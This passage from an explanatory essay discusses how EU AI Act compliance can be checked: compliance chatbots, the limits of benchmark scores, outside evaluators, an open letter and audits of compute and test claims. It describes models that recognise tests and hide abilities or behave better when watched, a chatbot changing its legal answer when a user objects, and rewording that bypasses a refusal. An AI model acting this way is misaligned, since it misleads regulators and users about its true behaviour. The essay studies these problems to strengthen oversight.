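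On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". The figure for the Commission's checker was 83%. Some of this caution is justified, because how the law applies depends on facts that the checker doesn't have. One chatbot changed its answer too easily. It classed a system as prohibited, then as high-risk when the user objected.

Tao and colleagues conclude that the checkers can help a firm get started but may create "a false sense of compliance". They selected the checkers in September 2025, before the AI Omnibus. They didn't establish the legally correct answer for every case, so their results are better evidence of what the checkers leave out than of how often they are wrong.

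### Why a test score is not a legal finding

Guldimann and colleagues point out that legal texts deliberately leave judges room for interpretation. A high-risk system must be "appropriately" robust, and no benchmark can determine whether a score of 0.8 is enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, says that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify that a system meets such a limit.

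Much of the Act also concerns what a company does, which a test of its model can't reveal. Even a developer with a very safe model breaks the law if it keeps no technical documentation. For high-risk systems, compliance also depends on the product's instructions and the people using it. Guldimann et al. and Emmerson et al. both state that their scores are not assessments of legal compliance.

Scores can still be good evidence. If a developer tells the AI Office that its model refuses to help with pathogens, and a public test shows that simple rewording gets around the refusal, the Office has a specific question to ask. A score is also more useful when the provider has set a limit beforehand, such as the hiring firm's two-point limit, because an authority can compare the score with it.

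### When a model recognises the test

A model that notices it is being tested may hide an ability, or refuse a harmful request that it would fulfil in normal use.

Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 5% of real cases. If it recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, the testers will measure

0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.01

or 1%. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct this, because the model recognises 80% of those as well. The testers would get a more precise estimate of the wrong number. If they knew the share of tests the model recognises, they could work backwards to 5%, but they can rarely measure it well.

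Emmerson and colleagues added their workplace scenarios partly to make tests harder to recognise. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 72.1 on the published questions to 51.5 in the scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 85.8 to 90.7. The experiment can't show whether DeepSeek's score fell because the model behaves better in obvious tests or because the scenarios also put pressure on it. In the example that the researchers publish, the system prompt gives the model a role "without external compliance or ethical constraints", so the model may have been following its instructions.

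### What outside evaluators can see

Most of the evidence about a model comes from the company that made it. Independent researchers can test the finished product and read what the company has published, but they can't see how much compute the training took or which test results the company left out.

An evaluator working with the company can see much more. Depending on the agreement, the evaluator may get access to the model before release, a version with few safeguards, the model's chain of thought and internal test results. The chain of thought may show that the model has detected a test, although a model can detect one without this appearing in its chain of thought.

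The code normally requires external evaluations, but the company chooses the evaluators and gives them access. Prandi and colleagues mention confidential work by METR and Apollo, two organisations that evaluate advanced models, so the public record probably understates how much testing takes place. While the results stay confidential, the public has to trust the company's account of them.

### The open letter of November 2026

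Three organisations that work on AI policy and safety, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this problem in an open letter to the EU's heads of state and government in the European Council. They were joined by two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and by researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, for example about compute use and evaluation results.

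The letter also calls for full enforcement of the Act and the code. The signatories want the Commission to be ready to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. CeSIA had already written to the Commission's president on 9 July with six other European organisations and with Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Brando Benifei. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* explains that the July letter was about whether the Commission would use the powers it was about to receive.

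Compute is probably the easier claim to verify, because training leaves traces outside the company's own calculations. The Commission's worked example of a model that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips came to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At the same efficiency, the 1.8 × 10^25 operations for the 200-billion-parameter model would take

370,000 × (1.8 × 10^25 ÷ 6.5 × 10^23) ≈ 10.2 million chip-hours

or about 43 days on 10,000 chips. The AI Office could compare this with the data centre's invoices or its records of use. If they showed 20 million hours, the developer would have to explain the rest. It might have a good explanation, such as failed experiments, which don't count towards the total. The check works less well for a company that owns its data centres, because it keeps those records itself.

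The AI Office could verify evaluation results by repeating a random sample of the tests. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 2% of a set of dangerous tasks, but the true figure is 10%. If the Office repeats 100 of the tasks, the chance that it sees two successes or fewer is about 1 in 500. A small team could therefore catch a large misstatement without redoing the whole evaluation. But the Office would learn nothing about risks the developer never tested, and a model that hid its abilities from the developer might hide them from the Office too.

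### Trade secrets, security and small firms

Companies have reasonable objections to disclosing everything, because details of their training data and methods are valuable to competitors. The AI Office's template for summaries of training data is already meant to balance transparency against business confidentiality. Confidentiality is a stronger reason not to publish a figure than not to have it checked, because an official or a contracted expert can check it without publishing it. Outsiders would then have to trust the AI Office instead of the company. The Office could reduce that problem by publishing which claims it had checked and whether they were accurate.

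Security is a harder problem. Every additional copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves, so evaluators should work on the company's own servers where possible. Publishing test questions is also risky, since developers may train on them and attackers may learn from them. Emmerson and colleagues publish their code and data but keep the harmful answers off their public dashboard. Official tests would probably have to stay partly secret to remain useful, which would make it harder for a company to challenge a bad result.

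Cost matters most for small providers of high-risk systems. Tao and colleagues note that these firms often lack legal expertise. Small providers may also have too little data for a reliable statistical test, as the hiring firm did. Shared test data or methods would help them more than another questionnaire. For the largest models, Christoph points to an international network that is developing common approaches to evaluation. Its members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Common approaches could spare a company from proving the same thing separately to each government.

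The cost argument is weak for developers of systemic-risk models. A company that can pay for ten million chip-hours of training can also pay someone to repeat a hundred tests. Cost doesn't seem to explain the missing training summaries either. The template is six pages long, and SpeakLeash, a volunteer-style open project, filled it in while OpenAI and Google, according to Blankvoort and colleagues, were still working out what it required.
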